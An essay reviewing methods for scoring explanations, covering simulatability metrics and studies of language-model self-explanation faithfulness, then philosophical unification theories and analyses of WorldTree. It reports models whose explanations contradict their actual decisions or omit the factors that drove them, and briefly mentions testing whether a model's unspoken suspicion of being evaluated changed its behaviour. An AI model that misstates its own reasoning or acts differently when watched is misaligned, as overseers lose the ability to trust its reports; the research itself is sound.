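Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict what a model will output. The predictor can be a person or another language model, and the usual measure is

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a predictor sees one loan decision and then guesses what the model will decide on 100 similar applications. It gets 70 right. It then reads the model's explanation of the original decision, guesses again and gets 79 right, a gain of 9 percentage points. Without the first round, an evaluator would credit the explanation with all 79, even though the predictor got 70 right unaided. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this two-round procedure to compare different styles of explanation, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs it with human users as well as language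 models.

The predictor in this example guesses what the model will do with new inputs, which researchers call counterfactual simulatability. Many earlier studies instead asked the predictor to guess the output being explained, which caused a problem that took several years to correct.

### Explanations that give the answer away

If a model explains its choice by writing "the answer is refrigerator", anyone can predict that it chose "refrigerator". This is called label leakage, which means the explanation helps the predictor only because it reveals the output. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that human explanations also give away the answer, about 85% of the time in a set of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time in e-SNLI. They don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since it is hard to explain an answer without hinting at it,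 but they wanted to know whether an explanation also contains something more useful.

Their score, LAS, uses a language model as the predictor. An explanation counts as leaking if the predictor can guess the output from the explanation alone, without seeing the question. The calculation is:

- LAS₁ = simulatability gain among explanations that leak
- LAS₀ = simulatability gain among explanations that do not leak
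- LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) ÷ 2

In a hypothetical set of 100 explanations, 80 leak. Among those 80, the predictor's correct guesses rise from 60 to 80, a gain of 25 points. Among the other 20, they fall from 12 to 8, a loss of 20 points. The overall gain is 16 points, but LAS is only 2.5. Similarly, explanations from one system that Hase and colleagues tested on e-SNLI let the predictor guess 93.7% of the system's outputs, but its LAS was −15.8 because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead. Human explanations had an LAS of 4.3 on the same data and 14.7 on the commonsense questions.

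LAS gives both groups equal weight, which makes it fragile when one group is small. If 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half the score. Human ratings didn't follow LAS. Crowd workers tended to prefer explanations that gave away the answer, so a developer who relied on their ratings could reward leakage.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, tried to measure only the new information in an explanation. They compare it with a vacuous one that merely joins the question to its answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One model, g′, sees only the vacuous explanation b. Another, g, sees b and the real explanation r. Each gives a probability for the answer y, and

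REV = log g(y given r and b) − log g′(y given b)

If the real explanation raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, REV is about 0.47 using natural logarithms. An explanation that adds nothing scores 0, and one that points to a different answer scores below 0. REV's weakness is that b already contains the answer. If g′ learns to copy the answer from b, the answer's probability is already close to 1, and even an excellent explanation can hardly raise it.

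Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, therefore try to make the predictor ignore the leak:

1. A small model guesses the answer from the explanation alone, and the researchers identify the words it relies on most.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, so that they no longer reliably indicate the right one.
3. The researchers train a predictor on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them.

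If x is the question, the score is the average over all questions of

log p(y given x and r) − log p(y given x)

where the first probability comes from the trained predictor and the second from a model that never sees an explanation. Jiang and colleagues tested the scores on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with supporting facts written by people. A good score should rank the human facts well above a mere restatement, and adding "The answer is True" to those facts should make little difference.

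| Explanation | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Human facts plus the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer joined in a sentence | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks the answer, because its group of non-leaking explanations is empty. REV scored the bare answer highest, and only RORA ranked the explanations sensibly.

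However, RORA's predictor had to find the correct answer in this experiment, whereas LAS's predictor has to predict the model's output, right or wrong. A high RORA score is therefore evidence that a text helps justify the correct answer, but not that the model used the reasons in the text.

A different way to avoid leakage is to turn the explanation into a new question for the model itself. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, use the example of a model that accepts "The dog is barking at the girl" as following from a premise and explains that a dog is an animal. If the model's decisions agree with that explanation, it should also accept "The animal is barking at the girl." The score compares the label that the model gives with the label that the explanation implies:

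FTC = 1 − distance between the model's label and the implied label

Counterfactual simulatability also largely avoids leakage. The predictor already knows the model's original answer in both rounds, so an explanation that repeats it gives the predictor no new information. Leakage remains a concern when researchers test an explanation on the same output it explains. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does this but uses only explanations made from parts of the input, partly because free text could reveal the output.

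### Normalized Simulatability Gain

A gain of 9 points is more impressive when the predictor could have gained only 10 than when it could have gained 50. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

In the loan example, NSG is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%, so the explanation removed a net 30% of the predictor's errors. A negative score means that explanations misled the predictor on average.

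How much an explanation helps the predictor depends heavily on the choice of new inputs. Suppose a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea after comparing their weights, and the predictor must then guess whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even a perfect explanation of the first answer wouldn't help much, because the predictor also needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by using records from real datasets that differ in at most two features. For instance, the model might be asked whether a 45-year-old man has heart disease, and the predictor would guess its answer for a similar patient in a different age group.

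The experiment covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, tested on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions came from seven datasets on topics such as diabetes, income, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. Five other language models acted as predictors. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Averaged over models, NSG was highest for diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

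In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would take no active measures. That explanation implies it would also continue with the men and women swapped, but it chose to swerve when the researchers tested this. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors into guessing wrong.

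A wrong prediction doesn't always mean that the explanation was false. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and that a change as small as a missing comma can alter its answer. They consider this a reason to distrust tests that change the input and watch the output. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of randomness by running two models repeatedly. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations achieved 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, whose explanations achieved 34.9%. Randomness accounts for some of the shortfall, but well under half. This estimate doesn't cover sensitivity to wording, although using real records at least avoids the strange sentences that random edits produce.

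### Whether models know something about themselves

An explanation might help a predictor only because it is sensible. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell in every family. The drop was largest for the GPT-5 models, from 35.9% to 31.7%, and smallest for Gemma 3, from 35.0% to 33.2%. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they make decisions.

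The replacement explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the benefit, although the models that wrote them had no access to the model being explained. Models trained on similar text probably make similar predictions about a heart patient, so one model can often guess another's reasons. Most of the measured gain is therefore not evidence of self-knowledge, and a high NSG may reflect a plausible guess.

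Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no evidence that models have even a small advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and also trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Both results could be right, because Karvonen and colleagues tested small models on yes-or-no predictions, not written explanations. But together they make it risky to prefer a model's account of itself merely because the model gave it.

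### Necessary and sufficient factors

NSG scores the whole explanation, but an auditor may also want to know whether each factor a model cites really affected its decision. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on two tasks, each with 100 artificial examples. In one task, a model read a client profile with 18 fields, chose one of 13 financial advisers, and named the three fields that influenced its choice most. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5 and named the three most important risks, such as profanity or a request for illegal advice.

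A factor is necessary if changing it changes the output, and sufficient if keeping it while removing the other changeable information preserves the output. Pawar and colleagues ran each altered input three times and calculated

- necessity = runs in which the output changed ÷ valid runs
- sufficiency = runs in which the output stayed the same ÷ valid runs

Suppose the researchers move a client from the youngest age group to the oldest, and the model picks a different adviser in two of three runs. The necessity of age is then 0.67. Next, they restore the client's age and replace the other 17 fields with "unknown". If the model picks the original adviser once in three runs, the sufficiency of age is 0.33.

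Using both measures catches cases that one alone would miss. For example, a prompt might contain two requests, each harmful enough to get the top rating by itself. Removing one leaves the rating unchanged, so neither request is necessary, but each is sufficient.

The table shows how well the order in which models cited their three factors matched the factors' measured scores, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. It also shows how often an uncited factor scored higher than the lowest-scoring cited one.

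| | Choosing an adviser | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Agreement with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Uncited factor more necessary | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Uncited factor more sufficient | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The models' explanations contained real information about their decisions but often left out a more important factor. In the prompt task, the models cited attempts to bypass safety rules most often, even though harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the ratings. More reasoning reduced some omissions. When GPT-5.4 chose advisers without reasoning, it left out a more sufficient factor in 76% of cases, compared with 40% at its highest reasoning setting.

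The 57.6% figure makes the explanations look worse than they probably are. It compares the best of 15 uncited fields with the worst of three cited ones, and each score comes from at most three runs, so some uncited fields may score higher by chance. On average, the three cited fields had a necessity of 0.584, slightly above the average of 0.561 for the three highest-scoring uncited fields. The sufficiency test also uses unusual inputs. A real client rarely has 17 unknown fields, and a model may treat such a profile differently from a complete one.

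### More of the same, or a change

A false explanation of a model can still predict its outputs if the factor it names is correlated with the one the model uses. Suppose a model decides loans by postcode but gives income as the reason. If richer applicants mostly live in the postcodes it favours, the explanation will correctly predict most new decisions. An auditor can show that the explanation is false by changing an applicant's postcode, keeping the income the same, and seeing that the decision changes.

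NSG tests something in between, because the researchers choose the inputs but take them from real records in which two features may change together. Pawar and colleagues isolate one factor at a time, and Karvonen and colleagues build a larger test around such changes. In one of their examples, Gemma-3-27B read a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function adds its second input to a random value, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 runs. The explanation that the names had misled Gemma also let someone predict that "upper" and "lower" would cause the error and that "multiplier" and "offset" would not, and both predictions were correct.

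Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such experiments to assess three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour, with or without help from a tool. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but seldom linked them. One tool's output explicitly described them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

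Descriptions of neurons, the small units in a network, show the same gap between association and effect. Bills and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write descriptions for about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and scored them by how well they predicted each neuron's activity. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found that descriptions could score highly despite serious errors. If a neuron responds only to "2000", the description "the years 2000 and 2001" is half wrong, but few samples of ordinary text contain "2001", so the mistake rarely lowers the score. When they wrote test sentences for 300 of the best-scoring descriptions, the neurons responded to only 64% of the sentences that should have activated them.

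Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these neurons as the descriptions suggest. For a neuron described as representing years, they would have the model complete "The year after 2023 is" while replacing the neuron's activity with its activity for another year. If the neuron represented the year, the answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the roles described.

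Later work has moved from single neurons to "features", which are patterns of activity across many neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found a slight negative correlation between how well descriptions predict when a feature is active and how well they predict the effect of changing it. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), descriptions based on the words a feature makes more likely captured its effects better than descriptions based on the text that activates it, and combining the two kinds worked best. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined the features with the strongest statistical association with an answer. The association was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of changing the feature, and the two had opposite signs in 21%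 to 50% of cases, depending on the model.

### How far intervention answers the objection

A test that uses interventions can often make the distinction that Valentino and Freitas say entailment misses. "Gemma always gets this function wrong" and the account of the misleading names predict Gemma's answer to the original prompt equally well, but the first fails once the names change. Similarly, if someone greased the sticks, the generalisation about warm sticks would fail, while the explanation based on friction would correctly predict that they warm less.

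Renaming the inputs shows that Gemma's answer depends on the names, but not how the model turns those names into a wrong range. Intervening inside the model may not show this either. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe an experiment in which changing the internal direction that seemed to represent a feature altered the output as expected, but so did changing an unrelated direction. The effect therefore didn't identify the mechanism responsible. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that an edit may push a model into a state it would never reach by itself, so the result may not apply to its normal operation. These problems matter to a researcher who wants to know what the model computes, but not to an auditor who only wants to know whether postcodes affect loan decisions.

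The approach is harder to apply to facts about the world. Karvonen and colleagues could investigate a model's behaviour for one or two dollars, and they acknowledge that anyone with access to the model could run the experiment instead of consulting an explanation. They treat the test as practice for cases where no clean experiment is possible, such as determining whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed what a model did. In school science, a grader usually can't run a clean experiment. A grader can't cool the ancient climate to see whether the palms disappear, and must rely on experiments that others have done or on benchmarks that supply the causal mechanism.

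Another obstacle is that the predictor may not need the explanation. A current language model would correctly predict that greased sticks warm less before reading about friction. The gain would then be zero however good the explanation was, and NSG would be undefined because a perfect baseline means dividing by zero. The measure works for model behaviour because the predictor doesn't already have the answer.

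*Explanations explained* (Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues, 2025) comes close to applying simulatability to facts. One model explains how two sentences are related, and a second uses the explanation to predict the relation. On e-CARE, where the question is whether one event caused another, average accuracy was 50% without an explanation, 59% with the human one and 89% with one from a small DeepSeek model. The researchers had edited the explanations to reduce label leakage, but DeepSeek had seen the correct answer before writing them. Its accounts of when that answer might not hold also raised accuracy, to 61%, slightly higher than with the human explanations that supported the answer.

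## Testing abstraction and general regularities

A simulatability test checks an explanation against one case or a few similar ones. Valentino and Freitas want evaluators to test more broadly whether an explanation connects its case to a regularity that also covers cases that look quite different. For example, friction explains why sticks get warm when rubbed together, but also why hands do and why a block of wood heats up under sandpaper. Much of the difficulty in turning this proposal into a score arises because the philosophical theory behind it concerns whole sets of explanations, while a grader usually has only one.

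### Explanation as unification

Friedman (1974) observed that physical scientists usually explain general patterns, such as water turning to steam when heated, and rarely single events. He argued that an explanation gives us understanding by reducing the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. The standard example is Newton's law of gravitation. The orbits of the planets and the fall of objects on Earth had seemed separate facts, and Newton derived both from one law.

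Friedman's way of counting facts ran into technical problems. Philip Kitcher took up the idea in *Explanatory Unification* (1981), but counted patterns of argument instead of facts. He developed this approach further in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (1989).

Kitcher's example begins with the sentence "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia". An allele is a version of a gene, and an organism is homozygous for an allele if it has two copies. Replacing the specific terms with letters gives a schematic sentence, "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". Filling instructions specify how to replace the letters, in this case A with the name of an allele and P with the name of an observable trait. An argument pattern consists of a series of schematic sentences, their filling instructions, and a classification that identifies which sentences are premises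 and which follow from them.

The simplest of Kitcher's patterns for genetics, slightly shortened, is:

1. There are two alleles, A and a, and A is dominant.
2. Individuals with AA or Aa have trait P, and individuals with aa have trait P′.
3. The parents have the allele pairs G₁ and G₂.
4. A parent passes on each of its two alleles with probability ½.
5. Therefore, the expected distribution of allele pairs among the offspring is D.
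6. Therefore, the expected distribution of traits among the offspring is E.

For sickle-cell anaemia, a is the sickling allele and P′ is the disease. If both parents are carriers (Aa), the chance that a child receives a from both is ½ × ½, so we should expect a quarter of such children to have the disease. The same six lines, with pea colours filled in, explain why crossing two hybrid yellow-pea plants gives about one green pea for every three yellow ones.

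A pattern is more stringent if it places more restrictions on the arguments that fit it. The unifying power of a set of patterns then

- rises with the number of conclusions that the patterns yield
- rises with their stringency
- falls with the number of patterns.

Kitcher gives no formula for trading these off against each other. On his account, an argument explains its conclusion only if it belongs to the explanatory store, the set of arguments that best unifies everything scientists accept at a given time. A grader therefore can't judge unification from the text of one explanation without also knowing what else the same pattern explains and whether a rival pattern explains more.

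Genetics also shows that an explanation can unify many cases without stating a general law. Later geneticists extended the pattern to genes that tend to be inherited together, and eventually to alleles that parents pass on more than half the time. Each extension replaced a general law with a blank to be filled in for each case. As Kitcher notes, it became hard to find any general law about how genes are passed on. A grader who looked for such a law in a modern geneticist's explanation might find none, even though the explanation follows a pattern that geneticists use constantly.

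One argument for unification is that it covers explanations in which causes are absent or irrelevant. Kitcher describes a party trick in which a telephone cord seems to be knotted around a pair of scissors. Anyone who misses one unobvious twist at the start can struggle for hours. A full record of one guest's movements would give the causes of that guest's failure, but the shape of the tangle explains why everyone who misses the twist fails. Some explanations in mathematics involve no causes. A drawing convinces most people that a smooth curve running from below a line to above it must cross the line. Bernard Bolzano wanted a proof from the properties of numbers instead, and the ideas behind that proof also cover functions that aren't smooth.

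### What unification does with the shadow and the pills

Kitcher's theory has to reject the argument from the shadow to the flagpole's height, which an entailment check passes. We normally explain an object's size by how it came into being and what has happened to it since. Kitcher calls this the origin-and-development pattern, and it works for flagpoles, organisms and mountain ranges. Suppose we want to explain the heights of 100 objects, of which 60 cast a measurable shadow:

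| Patterns accepted | Number of patterns | Heights derived |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and development | 1 | 100 |
| Shadow | 1 | 60 |
| Both | 2 | 100 |

The first option is the most unified. Replacing it with the shadow pattern loses conclusions, and adding the shadow pattern gains none.

Someone could reply that even an unlit object has a *disposition* to cast a shadow, from which we could derive its height. Kitcher answers that this disposition is really a long list of different ones. A thin sheet of glass would cast a shadow if someone coated it, and the lining of an embryo's gut would if someone unrolled it and shone a light on it. He doesn't allow such a list to count as a single property in a pattern. The restriction seems reasonable, but a program that scored unification would need a way to distinguish natural properties from artificial ones.

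The argument about the pills fails in a similar way, because a law about men who take them covers fewer cases than the law that men do not get pregnant. Kitcher also considers a harder case, in which a magician has "hexed" the salt, or put it under a spell. If all salt is hexable, then "hexable salt dissolves in water" covers just as many cases as "salt dissolves in water". Kitcher rejects the argument that uses "hexable" because a simpler argument reaches the same conclusion without it. The same reasoning excludes a law about men who *could* take the pills.

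### Objections and replies

The table above relies on the fact that some objects cast no shadow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* points out that even if every object cast enough shadows, they still wouldn't explain heights. It gives a clearer example from the philosopher Eric Barnes. Newton's laws let us calculate the future positions of the planets from their present positions and velocities, and the present ones from the future ones. Both calculations use the same laws and the same kind of premises, and yield equally many conclusions. Unification therefore gives no reason to say that the present explains the future rather than the reverse.

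One reply is that fundamental physics has no preferred direction of explanation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Kitcher can't use this reply, because he claims that our ordinary judgements about cause and effect come from our efforts to unify.

Another objection is that some unification only classifies. If we know that an animal is a polar bear, we can infer that it has a backbone and a heart and gives birth to live young. The same pattern of inference works for countless other animals, but the classification doesn't explain why polar bears have hearts. Similarly, in statistics, if a single factor accounts for the correlations between scores on 10 intelligence tests, we can calculate all 45 correlations from 10 numbers, one for each test's link to the factor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that we can learn anything about what causes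 people's performance from this economy alone.

A defender could require the unified cases to share a mechanism, as planets and falling objects do. That answers the objection but gives up Kitcher's ambition to derive causation from unification. Valentino and Freitas are in a better position because they never claimed to do without causes and want systems to identify "unifying causal mechanisms". Requiring both unification and a causal mechanism excludes the polar bear argument, whereas a score that measured only generality or reuse would allow it.

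Partial unification creates a different problem. Galileo's law of falling bodies seems to explain why a dropped stone speeds up, although Newton's theory explains this and much more. If only the most unified argument explains anything, Galileo's law explains nothing. But if less unified arguments still explain a little, then a man's birth control pills explain a little about why he doesn't get pregnant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a theory of explanation needs both a threshold, which the pill argument fails to reach, and a scale above it. A scoring system also needs both, because a scale without a threshold would give the pill argument a low but positive mark.

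Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, argues that Kitcher's theory can't even exclude circular arguments. The pattern "α, therefore α", where α may be any accepted sentence, yields every accepted conclusion but isn't at all stringent. If α may only be one of the conclusions of a respectable pattern, however, the circular pattern yields the same conclusions as the respectable one and is at least as stringent. Kitcher had proposed in 1981 to reject any pattern that, without its filling instructions, could yield every sentence. Gijsbers replies with "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon", which can't yield every sentence but is still circular.

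Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert avoid this by counting what an explanation forces us to assume. As Gijsbers describes their theory, deriving an observation from something else earns credit, while adding a basic hypothesis loses more credit than deriving one observation earns. They don't set exact values, but suppose a derived observation earns 1 point and a new hypothesis loses 2. The hypothesis "if someone rubbed these sticks together, they got warm" accounts for one observation, so it scores −1. The two friction facts lose 4 points, but if they account for ten observations, they score 6 overall. A circular argument earns no credit because it derives nothing new.

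This idea would help evaluators because it penalises the trivial conditionals that pass an entailment check, but it isn't a complete test. Gijsbers argues that neither theory can separate laws from generalisations that merely happen to be true. Gijsbers also argues that unification isn't necessary for explanation, since one surprising event can explain another that is no more surprising.

*Scientific explanation and understanding* (Bangu, 2016) describes a consensus that causal accounts have won this debate, and tries to revive unification. Evaluators can use unification as one measure among several without settling the dispute, but they would need to settle it to treat unification as the main function of an explanation, as the 2022 preprint did.

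### What biology textbooks contain

Valentino and Freitas also studied two collections of explanations to see whether the features philosophers discuss appear in real texts. The first was the Biology Why Corpus, which contains 193 questions and explanatory passages from an undergraduate textbook. They took a sample of 50 explanations and recorded which of 11 kinds of statement each contained. The shares they report include:

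| Kind of statement | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Processes or mechanisms | 75% |
| Definitions | 73% |
| Properties or attributes | 73% |
| Direct causal interactions | 71% |
| Functions or roles | 71% |
| Analogies or comparisons | 53% |
| "Is a kind of" or "is part of" | 43% |
| Probability or statistical relevance | 8% |

They conclude that mechanisms and causes are central to explanations, but that definitions and classifications matter equally because they connect particular cases to general ideas.

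With 50 explanations, the margin of error on the 75% figure is about 12 percentage points, and the true share of explanations with statistical statements could be from about 3% to 19%. The published figures fit counts out of 51 better than counts out of 50. If the sample had 51 explanations, the five most common kinds differ by only two explanations, which is too few to make their order meaningful.

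The study supports the modest claim that biology textbooks explain with more than causes, but it doesn't establish which statements an explanation *needs*. One passage explains why it matters that proteins can vary greatly in their sequence, and includes the reminder "most enzymes are proteins". That counts as a classification, but textbook writers may include such reminders to help students follow the chapter. A quarter of the explanations described no process or mechanism. This fits poorly with the preprint's claim that an explanation must cite causes and mechanisms, though some of these explanations may have cited a cause without describing how it worked.

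The category of analogies and comparisons is also weaker evidence of abstraction than it looks. One example, from an explanation of why blood transfusions need matching blood types, states that some bacteria in the body carry molecules very similar to those on type A and type B blood cells. A person with type A blood makes antibodies against the B-like bacteria, and these antibodies also attack type B blood. The similarity is part of the mechanism being explained, rather than an analogy that reveals a common pattern in two different phenomena.

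### What recurs in WorldTree

The other collection was WorldTree, which labels facts by their role. Central facts, such as "friction causes the temperature of an object to increase", express the scientific idea that a question tests. Grounding facts, such as "a stick is a kind of object", connect the general terms in a central fact to the things in the question.

Valentino and Freitas counted how often each central fact recurs in the 2,206 explanations they list. Most recur rarely, and a small number recur often:

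| Central fact (shortened) | Uses |
|---|---|
| Boiling or evaporation means changing from a liquid into a gas by adding heat energy | 33 |
| An adaptation has a positive impact on an animal's survival, health or ability to reproduce | 24 |
| Photosynthesis means that green plants convert carbon dioxide, water and solar energy into food and oxygen | 23 |
| Inheriting is when a parent passes a characteristic to its offspring through genetics | 23 |
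| Melting means changing from a solid into a liquid by adding heat energy | 21 |
| An object has the properties of the material it is made of | 20 |
| Objects are made of materials | 15 |

They then looked for chains of facts. The most common link between two grounding facts joined two "is a kind of" statements, as in "a human is a kind of animal" and "an animal is a kind of organism". There were 524 such links, compared with 73 in the next most common category. "Is a kind of" statements also led to central facts. For example, "water is a kind of liquid at room temperature" led to the boiling fact 20 times. Valentino and Freitas liken this to Kitcher's argument patterns, with "liquid" acting like a blank that the grounding fact fills with "water". They conclude that unification emerges naturally in explanations, "even if not intentionally modelled".

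WorldTree's design makes that conclusion hard to support. Its annotators reused existing sentences when they could, so repetition was partly a goal of the project. School exams also cover the same topics every year, and many questions about boiling will produce many uses of the boiling fact. Even that fact appears in only about 1.5% of the explanations.

Four of the five most reused facts define a process. They help a student recognise that a disappearing puddle is a case of evaporation, but the objection about classification applies to them. "The puddle evaporated" means that its water turned into gas, so a student who asks why that happened still needs to be told about the heat.

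The finding about "is a kind of" statements is partly true by definition. WorldTree defines grounding facts as those that link general terms to specific instances, and "is a kind of" is the usual way to write such a link. Valentino and Freitas also identified links between statements automatically, from shared words. One of the most common pairs is "metal is a kind of material" with "metal is a thermal energy conductor". Both contain "metal", but the second is already about metal, so using it doesn't require knowing that metal is a material.

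As further evidence, they note that the most reused central facts share fewer words with the questions they explain. They expected this because an abstract law should unify dissimilar cases. But an annotator who writes a fact for one question will probably borrow words from that question, and a fact that serves 30 questions can't closely match them all, so we would expect the same trend whether or not the reused facts explain anything.

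### A score based on reuse

Two years before the preprint, Valentino and colleagues had already built a unification score, in the study from which the sticks example comes. It ranks facts from the WorldTree bank for a new question. They reasoned that a fact is more likely to explain the new case if it has already explained similar ones. If h is the question joined to its answer and f is a candidate fact, then

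unification score(h, f) = sum of sim(h, z) over similar explained cases z whose explanation contains f

Here, sim(h, z) measures how many words the two cases share, with more weight on rarer words. The sum covers the 100 most similar cases. The program then combines the result with a relevance score, which measures how closely the words of the fact match the question:

total score = 0.83 × relevance score + 0.17 × unification score

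For the sticks question, the most similar cases include a question about rubbing sandpaper on wood and one asking which force produces heat. Suppose their similarities to the sticks question are 0.6 and 0.5, and both explanations contain the fact that friction raises temperature. That fact gets a unification score of 1.1. Even if it shares no words with the question and its relevance is 0, its total is 0.17 × 1.1, or 0.187. It now ranks above an irrelevant fact that mentions sticks, which might have a relevance of 0.2 and no reuse, for a total of 0.166.

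In the actual experiment, that fact rose from 1,472nd place to 21st. The table shows mean average precision (MAP) on the questions that Valentino and colleagues used to develop the system.

| Gold facts | Relevance only | Unification only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.461 | 0.219 | 0.545 |
| Central | 0.466 | 0.181 | 0.517 |
| Causes, processes and if-then rules | 0.248 | 0.209 | 0.368 |
| No words shared with question or answer | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.112 |

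On separate test questions, adding the unification score raised MAP from 0.430 to 0.508. A BERT-based system reached 0.563 but took about 10 hours on the 1,240 test questions, while the simpler program took 30 seconds. Adding the unification score helped most with causes, processes and if-then rules, which are often the core of an explanation. For facts that shared no words with the question, unification worked better alone because the relevance score lowered their ranking.

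The results are good evidence that similar questions have similar gold explanations, but not that reuse measures explanatory power, because the score reflects whatever habits the annotators had. If annotators had regularly explained the heights of objects by their shadows, facts about shadows would score highly for a new question about a flagpole's height, even though a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain its height.

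Valentino and colleagues also gave the three highest-ranked facts to BERT to help it answer multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 41.8% without facts to 49.4% with facts chosen by relevance and 51.6% with facts chosen by both scores. Most of the gain therefore came from relevance, which is based on word matching. The test measured whether the facts helped BERT find the answer, which doesn't show that they explain it.

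### General but empty

Grading explanations by how often their facts are reused can reward facts that explain very little. "Objects are made of materials" is one of the most reused central facts in WorldTree, and it is true but extremely general. A grader who rewarded reuse would prefer it to the fact that a planet's rotation causes day and night, which isn't in the reuse table but answers a question that most children ask.

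Suppose a model explains why rubbed sticks get warm by writing that a stick is a kind of object and that objects are made of materials. These statements imply only that sticks are made of materials, which is also true of sticks that no one has rubbed, so they don't explain the warmth. The explanation would still get full marks if it were graded only on whether it moves from an instance to a kind and from the kind to a regularity, because it includes both steps and both are correct.

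An entailment check would reject that explanation because the warmth doesn't follow from it. But it would accept a slightly better disguised version, "objects that are made of materials get warm when someone rubs them together". The warmth follows from this sentence, and deleting it would break the proof, so it looks necessary. Kitcher's treatment of hexable salt suggests the right test, which is to ask whether the condition about materials excludes any object. It doesn't, so the condition adds nothing, and the sentence is no better than "objects get warm when someone rubs them together".

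Dalal and colleagues left unification out of IBE-Eval. They wrote in 2024 that it "might not be straightforward to implement" and would probably require progress in both philosophy and language technology. The 2020 score was already a kind of implementation, but it depends on a fixed bank of facts and a collection of earlier explanations that use them. A language model writes its own sentences, so an evaluator would first have to decide when two differently worded sentences express the same regularity.

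The 2024 tutorial by Valentino and Freitas still presents unification power as a way to retrieve facts. The measures of explanation quality it lists include agreement with human explanations, faithfulness, robustness, logical validity and plausibility, but not unification.

### Checking the steps from a case to a regularity

A grader can test abstraction without measuring reuse by checking each step between the particular case and the general facts. For the sticks, the steps are:

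| Step | Statement | A failure at this step |
|---|---|---|
| From thing to kind | A stick is a kind of object | "A stick is part of a tree" is true of many sticks, but the friction facts don't mention trees |
| From action to kind | Rubbing together means moving against | "Rubbing is a kind of activity" leaves out the contact |
| First regularity | Friction occurs when two objects' surfaces move against each other | "Friction occurs when two objects are close together" is false |
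| Second regularity | Friction causes the temperature of an object to increase | "Friction warms wood" is true but too narrow to cover hands |
| Back to the case | The two sticks get warmer | "The two sticks catch fire" doesn't follow |

The check separates mistakes that a single score would combine. A model's explanation may include the correct physics but classify the case wrongly, or classify it correctly and then include a false rule. An entailment check of only the final conclusion wouldn't distinguish these errors and would pass some of them.

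The hardest judgement is how general each step should be. A stick is a piece of wood, a solid, an object and a thing. "Wood" is too narrow, since hands also get warm when rubbed together, and "thing" is too broad, since two shadows that pass over each other don't. A reasonable rule is to use the most general term for which the regularity is still true. Graders will disagree about borderline cases, and the rule doesn't suit every audience, since a young child may learn more from a sentence about wood.

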